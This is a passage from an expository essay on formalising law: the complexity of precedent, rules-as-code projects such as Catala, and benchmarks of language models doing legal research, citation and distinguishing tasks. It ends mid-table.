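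The general argument is the same. Nobody can rely on both decisions about the same x, so choosing precedents amounts to choosing values for X. Since no precedent fixes Y, the chosen precedents imply φ only if φ is true for every Y. A fast test for permission would therefore solve every problem at the second level. The problem is also no harder than that level, because an algorithm can guess a set of assessments and check the three conditions with a procedure that can solve NP problems.

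So no method can answer all such questions in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, the hierarchy would collapse into P, and a polynomial-time test for permission would exist. The claim that testing permission is harder than every problem in NP depends on a further unproved separation.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses case law made up entirely of contradictory pairs of decisions, so it also doesn't show that ordinary legal questions are slow to answer. A real question might involve five relevant assessments, which form only 32 sets. Backes and colleagues had not yet built a large database of real cases, so their work doesn't establish how often hard questions arise.

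Much of the difficulty also comes from the logic rather than from precedent. Canavotto's check is fast because her cases contain lists of factors instead of arbitrary formulas. With first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", no procedure can determine for every pair of formulas whether one implies the other. Backes and colleagues recommend a more limited language, a description logic called ALC, in which the basic checks always finish, although they can take exponential time. Designers can therefore gain some speed by choosing a language that expresses less.

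### Is a complete specification impossible?

Arguments that nobody can specify case law in full usually draw on Hart. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reads him as holding that judges need some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in every future circumstance. For a system of precedent, the argument can be set out like this:

1. A complete specification gives the outcome that the courts will reach in every dispute, including future ones.
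2. A later court may distinguish a precedent by relying on a relevant difference between the cases.
3. Nobody can list in advance every fact that later courts will treat as relevant.
4. When the precedents permit both outcomes, they do not determine which one a court will choose.
5. Some courts can overrule precedents.
6. Therefore, no finite case base fixes every outcome.
7. Therefore, nobody can describe a system of precedent formally.

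Premise 1 is a definition, and it combines the demands for completeness and for correctness over time.

Premise 2 is true, but it proves less than it seems to. If the list of factors is fixed, courts will eventually run out of differences to rely on. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) examines a model of trade secrets law with 26 factors. These give 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible descriptions of a case, so a court comparing whole cases can nearly always find a difference. But the model divides each case into a tree of smaller questions, and no question depends directly on more than five others or on more than five factors. At most 2⁵, or 32, decisions would therefore settle any one question, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle the entire tree, even if courts used only the facts and outcomes of earlier cases.

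So a finite case base can fix every outcome if the list of factors never grows and no court overrules a precedent. Premise 4 would then also no longer support the argument, because no open cases would remain. The sixth step therefore depends on premises 3 and 5.

One objection to premise 3 is that judgments are finite. Any fact a court could state in, say, a million words appears in a finite, though enormous, list of possible sentences. A programmer could in theory start from that list and never need to add to it. But courts would still have to decide which sentences describe legally relevant facts and which side those facts favour, so the premise still holds as a claim about relevance.

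Premise 5 supports the conclusion independently. Even if 150 precedents settled every question in trade secrets law, a supreme court could overrule one of them the next day, and an answer based on it would then be wrong. A legal system could prevent this only by forbidding all its courts to overrule precedents, as the House of Lords forbade itself between 1898 and 1966, and even then Parliament could change the law.

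The sixth step therefore holds for any system whose courts may recognise new factors or overrule precedents, including every common-law system discussed so far. Better software would not change this, because the step concerns what the existing cases determine.

The seventh step does not follow, and the formal models refute it. The rules of chess define every legal move without predicting which one a player will make. The reason model likewise defines which decisions a court may make, and how each decision changes what later courts may do. Canavotto extends it to contradictory precedents, and Di Florio and colleagues describe rank, date and overruling. The theorem about *PriCL* is also evidence against the step, because proving how hard it is to test permission requires an exact definition of permission.

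These models leave out the choice of factors and the exercise of discretion, but saying so in defense of the seventh step only repeats the sixth. A formal description can include a place for a judge's decision without predicting that decision, just as the rules of chess do for a player's move.

A better objection is that courts can change the rules of precedent, as the House of Lords did in 1966 and the Court of Appeal did in 2020, whereas chess players cannot change the rules during a game. Courts can therefore make a formal model of precedent outdated, but the model can still be exact when written.

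## Writing legislation as code

Rules as code is the practice of publishing or maintaining legislation in a form that computers can execute. It has the same aim as the 1983 nationality program, but governments now do much of the work themselves. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand's Better Rules programme began the practice in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year. In 2020 a government department in New South Wales translated the state's community gaming regulation into code, and the state's consumer protection agency built a compliance tool on that code. The French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala.

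### How Catala works

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, introduced the language with section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which concerns the profit from selling a home. Its first paragraphs work roughly like this:

- **Paragraph (a):** the seller pays no tax on the gain if they owned the home, and used it as their principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale.
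- **Paragraph (b)(1):** the untaxed gain cannot exceed $250,000.
- **Paragraph (b)(2)(A):** for a married couple filing jointly, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the use requirement, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years.

A programmer and a lawyer encode the section together. They copy each paragraph into the file and write its code directly underneath, so that a lawyer can later check the code against the text.

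They start by declaring the facts that the rules depend on, which forces some decisions. One is how long "two years" lasts. A regulation made under the section counts every year as 365 days, so the code requires 730 days. Another is whether the seller must have owned the home and lived in it at the same time. Paragraph (a) isn't explicit about this, but the periods need not overlap, so the program keeps two separate lists of dates.

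The programmer then writes the base rule, which sets the limit at $250,000. The couple's limit of $500,000 is a second definition of the same quantity, and the programmer marks it with the keyword "exception". Without the keyword, both definitions would apply to a qualifying couple, and the program would stop with an error. Merigoux and colleagues treat such an error as a sign that either the programmer has made a mistake or the law is flawed.

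Catala turns each definition into a term of the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the base rule and c is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

| Exceptions that apply | Is j true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Either way | Conflict error |
| Exactly one | Either way | The value of that exception |
| None | Yes | c |
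| None | No | No value |

An exception can have its own exceptions, because each e can be another term of this form. The scheme is a version of the non-monotonic logics described earlier, with the priorities written into the program. It suits statutes because drafters usually state a general rule first and qualify it later.

Suppose a couple makes a gain of $400,000. If both spouses lived in the house for two years, the exception applies and they pay no tax on the gain. If only one did, it does not apply, and the next paragraph sets the limit at the sum of what each spouse could have excluded if unmarried. That comes to $250,000 for one and nothing for the other, so $150,000 is taxable. The program therefore has to run the rules for a single person twice.

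Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify the core steps that convert Catala into an ordinary program. The proof guarantees that the computer will apply the rules as written in Catala. It doesn't cover the translation of the statute into Catala, which depends on the lawyer's reading of the statute.

To check that step, encoders compare the program's answers with known results. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages (Grimmelmann, 2022, *Programming Languages and Law*), and the tax authority's program for it depends on M, a custom language from 1990. Researchers worked out what M does and wrote a modern compiler for it, Mlang. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that Mlang passed all 476 usable tests that the tax authority's lawyers had written for 2018.

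Merigoux and colleagues also encoded French family benefits in Catala and say they found a bug in the official implementation. (Bae describes the result differently, as a match with the official simulator and a rule missing from OpenFisca, another rules-as-code framework.)

Tests like these are good at finding programming errors. But the 476 cases record how the tax administration interprets the tax code. A court could reject that interpretation, and Mlang would then be wrong despite passing every test.

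### Why tax and benefits suit code

Merigoux and colleagues chose areas of law in which the things being counted are well defined and officials are not generally expected to exercise judgment. Grimmelmann adds that a field suits a special-purpose language when it uses rules instead of broad standards, when the people in it value clarity highly, and when the same structures recur often. Tax and benefits are also practical to encode because governments have to calculate these amounts for millions of people, which gives encoders plenty of past results to test against.

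Someone still has to interpret the law to supply the program's inputs. The program for section 121 takes as input the dates on which a house was someone's principal residence. A person who splits the year between two houses must decide which one is the principal residence before the program can calculate anything. The Polish tax dispute over "incurring the cost" was also about the meaning of a phrase, which arithmetic could not have settled.

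In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe more of these problems, which they met when encoding an Australian statute on the design and sale of financial products and the regulator's guidance on it. They observe that early encoders mostly picked prescriptive clauses and read them literally, and that some advocates still do. Since 1998, Australian courts have favoured reading a provision in light of its context and purpose, so a strictly literal encoding follows a method the courts do not use. Even a literal reading may not be unique. Burdon and colleagues cite a two-sentence provision for which a researcher found forty-eight interpretations, all resulting from its syntax.

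### Do two encoders write the same program?

Encoding legislation is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, repeat an anecdotal estimate that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. At that rate, one person would need 700 to 875 working days to encode the French tax code. A large project therefore needs a team, and its members must write compatible code.

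Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, tested whether people who encode the same legislation separately produce the same code. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a larger encoding project, separately encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Each had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks. They encoded only the text of the Act, not the case law.

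In the first week they worked on exceptions to infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study, and could not communicate with each other. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on key terms, then separately encoded provisions on the nature of copyright and its infringement. A term here is a basic statement that can be true or false, such as "the work is a literary work", and a rule combines terms into an "if … then" statement.

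The researchers measured the similarity of two coders' work as the number of items they shared divided by the average number the two had written. In the first week, according to the full figures Witt and colleagues later published, the three pairs of coders shared 11.54, 1.26 and 0 percent of their terms, and no pair shared any rules. Each coder had written between 47 and 106 terms, so one pair shared about six terms, another about one, and the third none.

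| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The clean-up standardised features such as capital letters, tenses and the word "the". It raised the agreement a lot, which means much of the original difference was in spelling and style. The comparison also counts rules as different when they are structured differently but always give the same answer. For example, one coder may write "if A or B, then C" while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The figures therefore don't measure how often the three programs would have disagreed about an actual dispute.

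Some differences did concern the law. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. One coder treated these as ordinary terms and omitted the obligation that "shall" creates. One coder also made "research or study" a single term, while another made it two. An Australian court had considered the two words separately, so the two-term version was closer to the case law that the coders had been told to leave out.

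The meeting may not explain all of the rise in the second week, because the coders were working on different provisions that may have been easier to agree on. Three people are also too few to generalise from. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up on the same Act with two groups of four, who built every term from a few fixed sentence patterns. It reports a significant improvement over the first experiment. Teams can evidently learn to write alike, but agreement within a team isn't evidence that a court would read the Act the same way.

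### One electoral law, several parliaments

The coders in Australia disagreed about words and structure. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) used the votes from Italy's September 2022 general election to show that an electoral law can leave room for different programs even when every sentence in it is clear.

The Italian rules first determine how many proportional seats each coalition or independent list wins nationally. They then distribute those seats among 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, each group receives seats in proportion to its vote, rounded down, and the leftover seats go to the groups with the largest fractions. A group that has already reached its national total receives no more seats.

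The problem is the word "already", which presupposes an order that the statute doesn't specify. Suppose two constituencies, North and South, each have one leftover seat. Party P has the largest fraction in both but is entitled to only one more seat nationally, and party Q is next in line. If officials start in the North, P's candidate wins there and Q's wins in the South. If they start in the South, the reverse happens. Each party gets one seat either way, but different people enter parliament.

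Coppola programmed three readings of the procedure, building on an earlier analysis of the text by Silvia Crafa:

- **One constituency at a time:** the result depends on the order. Reversing the order replaced 6 deputies with 6 others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes.
- **The reading that officials apply:** the order makes no difference unless there are ties. It elects four people who would have lost to four others under the first reading, taking the constituencies in the order of the official worksheets.
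- **A reading modelled on an older electoral law:** in that same order, it leaves two seats that no stated rule can fill.

The program for the official reading matched the official record on 389 of the 391 seats it covered. The other two were among four seats that a parliamentary committee had placed under investigation, so it is unclear whether the program or the record was wrong about them.

Coppola claims only that each of the three readings is a possible way to execute the text, not that a court would accept them all. With that qualification, the study is good evidence that encoding can reveal a gap that lawyers might miss by reading one clause at a time. But somebody had to look for the alternative readings, because a program that ran only the official one would have reproduced the election almost perfectly without revealing the others.

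### Checking encoded rules against what people did

A person who encodes a law and also writes the answer key for testing the program may make the same mistake in both. To avoid this, Bae compared encoded rules with independent records. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized companies, and listed companies disclose in each annual report whether they have that status. These reports provided 10,901 records from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023.

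Bae's own encoding agreed with 89.1 percent of them. One of the most important provisions was outside the main text, so an encoder who worked only from the current definition would have missed it. When Korea replaced its size tests in 2015, this transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding it and a rule that a company can have only one grace period raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent.

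The remaining 11 percent includes disagreements that did not come from Bae misreading the law. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third seemed to involve tests of a company's independence that the program leaves out, and about a quarter seemed to involve grace periods that companies had used before the data began. Some companies may also have assessed themselves incorrectly.

The records were most informative about a sentence with two possible meanings. Under one reading, a company that was still too large after March 2018 got a further three-year grace period. Under the other, it lost its status at once. No court or ministry appears to have decided which reading is correct. The two readings give different answers for 189 records, and the companies' disclosures fit immediate loss in 130 of them and the grace period in 59. The split was close before Bae corrected errors in how a program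 had extracted the disclosures. Companies' behavior is useful evidence of how a rule works in practice, but a court could still choose the grace period.

Bae also had language models encode the rules. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was given exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's encoding 98.9 percent of the time and with the companies' disclosures 89.0 percent of the time. The first figure measures only how closely the model reproduced one person's reading of the provisions. Models like this could do much of the encoding, which would make choosing a reading a larger share of the remaining work.

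### What to do with terms that courts interpret

The simplest way to handle an open term is to leave it as a question for the user. The copyright coders did this with "sufficient acknowledgment" and "reporting news", marking each with an asterisk and a note to consult the case law. The program then stays correct when courts reinterpret the term, because it contains no interpretation that could become outdated. But the user then has to interpret the term. A café owner who wants to know whether a use is lawful may not know how courts have read "reporting news", and two users with the same facts can give different answers and get different results.

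An encoder can instead write the leading case into the program as a further rule. This would be easy to type in Catala. For the ban on "using" a gun in a drug crime, the base rule could be that active employment counts as use, from *Bailey*, with an exception for someone who accepts a gun as payment, from *Watson*. Users get a definite answer, and if two cases conflict, the program stops with an error unless someone has ranked them. But the encoder has to extract the rule from a judgment and choose how general to make it, as with *Donoghue*, and someone has to keep watching for later decisions. Where no court has ruled, the encoder can't ask one what a statute means, at least in Australia, because its courts may decide only disputes about an immediate right, duty or liability, as Witt and colleagues explain.

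When the courts have not chosen between readings, the program can present its encoding as one interpretation among several, or run more than one. Grimmelmann mentions a legal programming language, s(LAW), that returns a separate answer for each way of resolving an ambiguity. Returning every answer is the most candid option, but an office that has to pay or refuse a benefit needs a single one. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten doubtful terms with two readings each give 1,024. In practice there may be far fewer different answers, because most readings give the same result for most people. Bae's two readings give different results for fewer than 2 percent of the records, so a program that reported both would still give one answer for the rest.

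Whichever approach encoders choose, the code is easier to maintain if it follows the statute's structure, as the nationality program did and Catala does. This matters a great deal in tax law, which changes often. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) counts 21,040 versions of the 3,696 articles in France's general tax code, an average of 5.69 each. The article on tax-exempt income has had 94 versions.

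The drawback of a parallel structure is that programmers inherit the statute's arrangement, including definitions that a later paragraph rewrites. It also doesn't help them when a court changes the law but the text stays the same, as happened with dishonesty. A judgment has no obvious place in a file organised by statutory paragraph, particularly if it affects the same word in several Acts.

### Does encoding clarify the law or freeze it?

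Supporters of rules as code expect it to reduce ambiguity, make the rules easier to follow and speed up public services. Without an official encoding, every bank and government office has to interpret the same statute for itself, and the copyright experiment suggests that their interpretations might differ considerably. The strongest argument for rules as code is that policy officials, drafters and programmers can discover a gap while it is still easy to fix if they write the text and the code together, as New Zealand's Better Rules project proposes. For example, if the legislature had seen Coppola's three programs before voting, it could have added a sentence about the order of operations.

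The legal scholar Laurence Diver accepts much of this. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver welcomes software that labels the parts of a statute or checks a draft for contradictions, because the result is still an ordinary text that people can argue about. Diver objects when officials use encoded rules to make decisions or to tell people what their rights are.

Diver's central argument is that a written rule leaves time between reading it and acting on it for a citizen to argue for a different meaning, whereas code does not. An encoder chooses a meaning before the case arises, and the program applies it immediately. Lawyers and officials misread statutes too, but Diver thinks people are less likely to question a reading when it comes from a computer, and they may not know that someone chose it. Another objection, a constitutional one, is that the authority to settle what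 a statute means belongs to the courts but would in practice pass to whoever writes the code.

Case law makes the problem worse. Lawyers describe a statute as "always speaking" because courts can adapt its words to new circumstances. Diver worries that an encoding will be "never listening" and go on applying a reading after a court has rejected it.

Experience with automated government gives this some support. Diver cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, which found that the rules in the digital system for the benefit Universal Credit diverged from the legislation. The system also left staff no room for workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when that would be fair. In Australia, the "robodebt" system matched data automatically to accuse welfare recipients of being overpaid. Its designers had built in legal errors, and the government raised hundreds of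 thousands of false debts before a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Neither was a model rules-as-code project, and the charity thought careful design could have avoided some of Universal Credit's faults. But both cases show that applying the same reading of the law to everyone is a benefit only if that reading is correct.

An interpretation can also become fixed without being encoded, as when the Home Office applied a mistaken view of "settled" for more than seventeen years. If it had published its rules as code, with the assumption about European workers written beside section 50, a lawyer might have challenged the assumption much sooner. Whether encoding hides or exposes an interpretive choice therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can read the code and whether the person affected learns which interpretation produced the answer.

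The legislative drafter Matthew Waddington, a supporter of rules as code, wants to limit the claims made for such programs. He distinguishes a system that states an Act's provisions from one that advises people how the Act affects their rights. Governments already publish statutes without adding the case law, and in his view an encoding can also leave it out. Diver thinks that could work if the limits are clear to users, though a company using a bare encoding of the Sherman Act would still get the result that every restraint of trade is illegal.

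Diver's objection is strongest when the code itself is the law, as some enthusiasts have proposed. A judge who found a gap in the code would presumably write a judgment in ordinary language. A programmer, probably a government employee, would then have to interpret the judgment to change the code, and people could dispute that interpretation too. Diver concludes that encoded rules should never have legal effect. The objection is much weaker against a published calculator whose users can still appeal to a court on the words of the statute.

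## Language models applying case law

A language model can work directly from the judgments, whereas someone who encodes the law as a program has to choose a reading of it before anyone uses the program. A user can give the model the opinions in *Donoghue* and *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*, ask whether the maker of a defective lift owes a duty to its passengers, and get an answer with reasons, without anyone first specifying whether the rule covers only drinks or products in general.

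A language model can therefore answer a legal question without anyone first writing a specification. But each answer still depends on the choices that go into a specification, such as the level of generality at which to read *Donoghue*, and those choices may differ from one answer to the next. Anyone who wants to check an answer also needs an independent account of what would make it right.

### How a model produces an answer

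A language model has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one token at a time. For legal research, developers usually connect it to search tools. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, used an arrangement that works like this:

1. The model searches the web and a database of American court opinions.
2. It fetches the documents that look useful and stores them.
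3. It looks up passages in the stored documents, because some opinions are too long to process at once.
4. It repeats these steps as often as it needs to, then submits a written answer with citations.

In the earlier notation, an encoded rule computes f(d, B) from a description d and a case base B. A language model computes something more like g(q, B′), where q is the user's question in ordinary prose and B′ is whichever cases the model retrieves. If two people describe the same accident in different words, q differs, and the model may retrieve different cases. Most systems also choose tokens partly at random, so even the same question can get different answers.

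The reason model rules out any decision that contradicts a precedent. A language model may avoid such contradictions most of the time, but the way it works does not guarantee that it will treat similar cases alike.

### Finding the governing cases

In *UK-PRBENCH*, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026) tested only the search step. From 64,284 British judgments, they took paragraphs that cite a particular paragraph of an earlier case and removed the citation. Embedding models then ranked 8,739 candidate paragraphs by how closely each matched the citing one. These models turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

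The best set-up ranked the paragraph the judge had cited first for only about half of the 4,403 test queries. Without extra training on this task, the best program ranked it first for 40 percent and in the top fifty for 81 percent. These scores probably understate how useful the search is, since another paragraph may make the same point as the cited one, but a real search covers far more than the 8,739 paragraphs in this test.

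A model with search tools can try again when its first search fails. Drozdov and colleagues tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions that practising lawyers had written about American law. Each question came with a list of things a correct answer must contain, nine on average. An answer passed only if it contained all of them and its citations were genuine.

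Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 percent. Without the tools it scored 8.7 percent, so most of its success came from finding and reading authorities rather than from memory. Models have improved since then. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's live leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.8 percent, and three other models were half a point behind.

The original study also breaks down the results by type of question. These are averages over the thirteen models:

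| What the question involves | Number of questions | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 413 | 27.2% |
| Applying precedent to a set of facts | 240 | 23.3% |
| Deciding whether a precedent is still valid | 42 | 29.0% |
| Resolving conflicting precedents | 25 | 25.6% |
| Working out whether courts agree | 27 | 17.9% |

The last three rows contain so few questions that the differences between them could be due to chance. The broader group of 116 questions that required reconciling several authorities is more informative. The models passed these 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.9 percent for the rest. Every model did worse on this group, and this was still true on the November leaderboard.

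The grading is strict. With partial credit, the same thirteen models earned between 68 and 86 percent of the available marks. Strict grading suits legal advice because one missed exception can reverse the conclusion. But without scores for lawyers graded the same way, it is hard to judge how far the models fall short of professional work.

Sometimes the governing case is missing from the search results, or no court has decided one. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do then, using an older set of questions called CaseHOLD. Each question contains a passage from an American opinion that cites an earlier case, with the court's summary of the earlier holding removed. The model has to pick the missing summary from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the right summary with a wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions.

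The best text-generating model answered 88.2 percent of the original questions correctly. When the right summary was missing, the six text-generating models picked a wrong one in 38 to 86 percent of items. Most of them were small, cheap models, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might well do better. A model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked a wrong summary in only 30 percent of these items, but it also chose "none of these" in 26 percent of the items that did contain the right summary.

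### Invented citations

The best-known failure of language models in law is citing cases that do not exist. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a 2024 study that asked public models about American federal cases and found rates of false answers from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. Commercial research tools, some advertised as free of hallucinations, did better because they retrieved real documents first. Demir notes that they still gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries.

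In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The share of invented citations fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

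Systems that work from documents now do much better than the 2024 tools. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a specialised OpenAI model, Astra for Law 6.2, with 0.03 serious hallucinations per task, or about one per 33 tasks. One of the tasks is to review contracts that the user supplies, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent material than open-ended research does. The model met 94.4 percent of the requirements but completed only 20.8 percent of the tasks without a fault, so most of its failures were omissions or errors other than serious hallucinations.

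Courts are nevertheless seeing more matters involving AI hallucinations. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 of them, including 1,264 from 2026. These counts don't measure how often models make mistakes, because they also depend on how many people use the models and how many users check the results.

In 933 of those matters, somebody cited a real case for a proposition it does not support. This error is harder to catch than an invented case. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but to check what a real case supports, someone has to read it and work out its ratio, which raises the same difficulties as *Donoghue* and *Mullen*.

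Models can help with the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and added misstatements produced by models. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4 percent of all the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0 percent. These figures imply that only about two in five of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to sort through many false alarms.

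### Recognising that a precedent has been overruled

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) reports tests of five models on 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later decision and had three tasks. The first was to name every case that the decision overruled. The second was to say whether it overruled a particular case, and the correct answer was always yes. The third was to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one.

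| Model, all from 2025 | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

A model needs no legal understanding to answer correctly in the last column, since it can reject the claim by comparing two dates. The middle column mixes two kinds of failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs, although it could usually name the overruled case when asked an open-ended question. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. A lawyer would be much better off with "unknown" than with a wrong denial, because "unknown" would prompt them to check.

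GPT-5 also did much worse on old cases. It named every overruled case for 82 percent of the decisions since 1954 but only 35 percent of those before 1882, of which there were just 17.

The models received the overruling decision, which made the task easier than real research, where someone who starts from the old case has to discover that a later one exists. The dataset also leaves out cases that courts limited or discredited without overruling them. It would exclude a case like *Ghosh*, whose test for dishonesty in English law was rejected by the UK Supreme Court in remarks that were not strictly binding.

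Later models no longer seem especially weak at judging whether a precedent is still valid, at least when they have search tools. In the *Legal Research Bench* results, these questions were no harder than average for the models of early 2026. On the November leaderboard, the score on the wider group of questions about changes in the law over time was 27.3 percent, against 28.4 percent overall. These scores are lower than Zhang and colleagues' best scores because each answer had to be complete in every respect, so they do not show a decline.

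### Distinguishing

A court that distinguishes a precedent has to identify a difference between the cases that justifies another result. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) divides this reasoning into three tasks of increasing difficulty. The study uses CATO's factors for trade secrets law and a diagram showing which factors support which broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret.

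Suppose the plaintiff won the precedent partly because of security measures, and the new plaintiff took none.

1. **List the distinctions.** The missing security measures are one, because they helped the winner of the precedent and are absent now. A new factor against the precedent's winner would be another.
2. **Assess one distinction.** The defendant can emphasise the missing measures if nothing else in the new case effectively supports the claim that the plaintiff tried to keep the secret. The plaintiff can downplay them if something else does, such as restrictions on what outsiders could do with the information.
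3. **List every significant distinction.** A distinction is significant if the defendant can emphasise it and the plaintiff cannot downplay it.

The diagram marks each link as strong or weak. A factor with a weak link to a concern gives no effective support if an opposing factor has a strong link to the same concern. A conventional program applied these definitions to produce the answer key. Each task had 253 scenarios, and each case had four factors.

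| Task | Five reasoning models of 2025 | Qwen3 without step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% | 100% |
| Assess one distinction | 65–92% | 30% |
| List every significant distinction | 11–34% | 0% |

The fall in the last row is only partly explained by the fact that one wrong judgment makes the whole list wrong. GPT-5 assessed single distinctions correctly 92 percent of the time. If a scenario had four distinctions and the errors were independent, it should have got all four right about 72 percent of the time, but no model scored above 34 percent.

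The study's title refers to another finding, that models used more tokens on answers they got wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because difficult scenarios could lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. The comparison in the table suggests that reasoning helps a great deal.

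The low scores are probably out of date, because the task required only deduction. The models were given the factors, the side each factor favoured, the diagram and the definitions.

### Deduction and the choice of premises

Deduction is no longer the obstacle to automating legal reasoning. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes the proofs. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Systems that can write such proofs should have little trouble applying a page of definitions about trade secrets.

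A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises. That is usually enough in mathematics, because mathematicians agree on the axioms, but lawyers often disagree about the premises. Using the case law as it stood in 1933, a model could read *Donoghue* as covering only articles for consumption and prove that the case made nobody liable for defective underpants. It could also read the case as covering products in general and prove the opposite, and Lean would accept both proofs.

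The nationality program had the same limitation. Users had to answer the disputed question about Antoine Roehrig's mother themselves, and a stronger prover would not have helped them.

Choosing premises means finding the relevant cases, deciding how general their rules are, and deciding which facts of the new dispute matter. The research scores suggest that models are getting better at this where the law is settled. The best result rose from 43 percent among the first models tested to 56 percent among those on the November leaderboard. But where no court has chosen a premise yet, a model cannot find one by searching.

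### Rewording the question

If a model chooses its premises anew each time it answers, rewording a question might change its answer. A good test would be to describe one dispute in several ways, without changing the legally relevant facts, and check whether the model cites the same precedents and reaches the same result. The closest available evidence comes from other tasks.

*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade other models' work, using 880 items. Rewording the request lowered their agreement on all four grading tasks, even after allowing for how often each model disagreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. Agreement fell most when the models had to give a rating on an ordered scale. By contrast, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five leading models each gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings of a moral dilemma in nine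 or ten pairs out of ten. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate, and moral dilemmas do not require a model to search for legal authorities.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models labelled passages in contracts while the researchers varied how many labels they requested at once and in what order. Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, changed 15 of its 90 labels between two of these conditions. Nine of the changes corrected a mistake and three introduced one. The researchers also found questions on which a model gave the same wrong label every time, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

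A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) discusses the risk that a lawyer or judge will keep rewording a question until the model gives the preferred answer. People already choose between dictionaries in this way. In a 2024 appeal, federal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" because an insurance dispute seemed to depend on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He recommended publishing both the questions and the replies, which would at least let the other side try a different wording.

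Models can also leave out a meaning. When Newsom asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT mentioned the sled but omitted the word's regional meaning, a woollen hat. If every court consulted the same model, they would all make the same omission. Corbo calls this a monoculture, in which a tool that is more accurate than each alternative can still make the whole system worse because all its users make the same errors. The danger is greater for case law than for most uses, because a mistaken reading that several courts adopt can become precedent.

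### Deciding whole cases

Several experiments have compared models with human judges. In Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the task repeated an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges. The participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from a real one before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied two things independently:

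| | The lower court followed precedent | The lower court departed from precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sympathetic defendant** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
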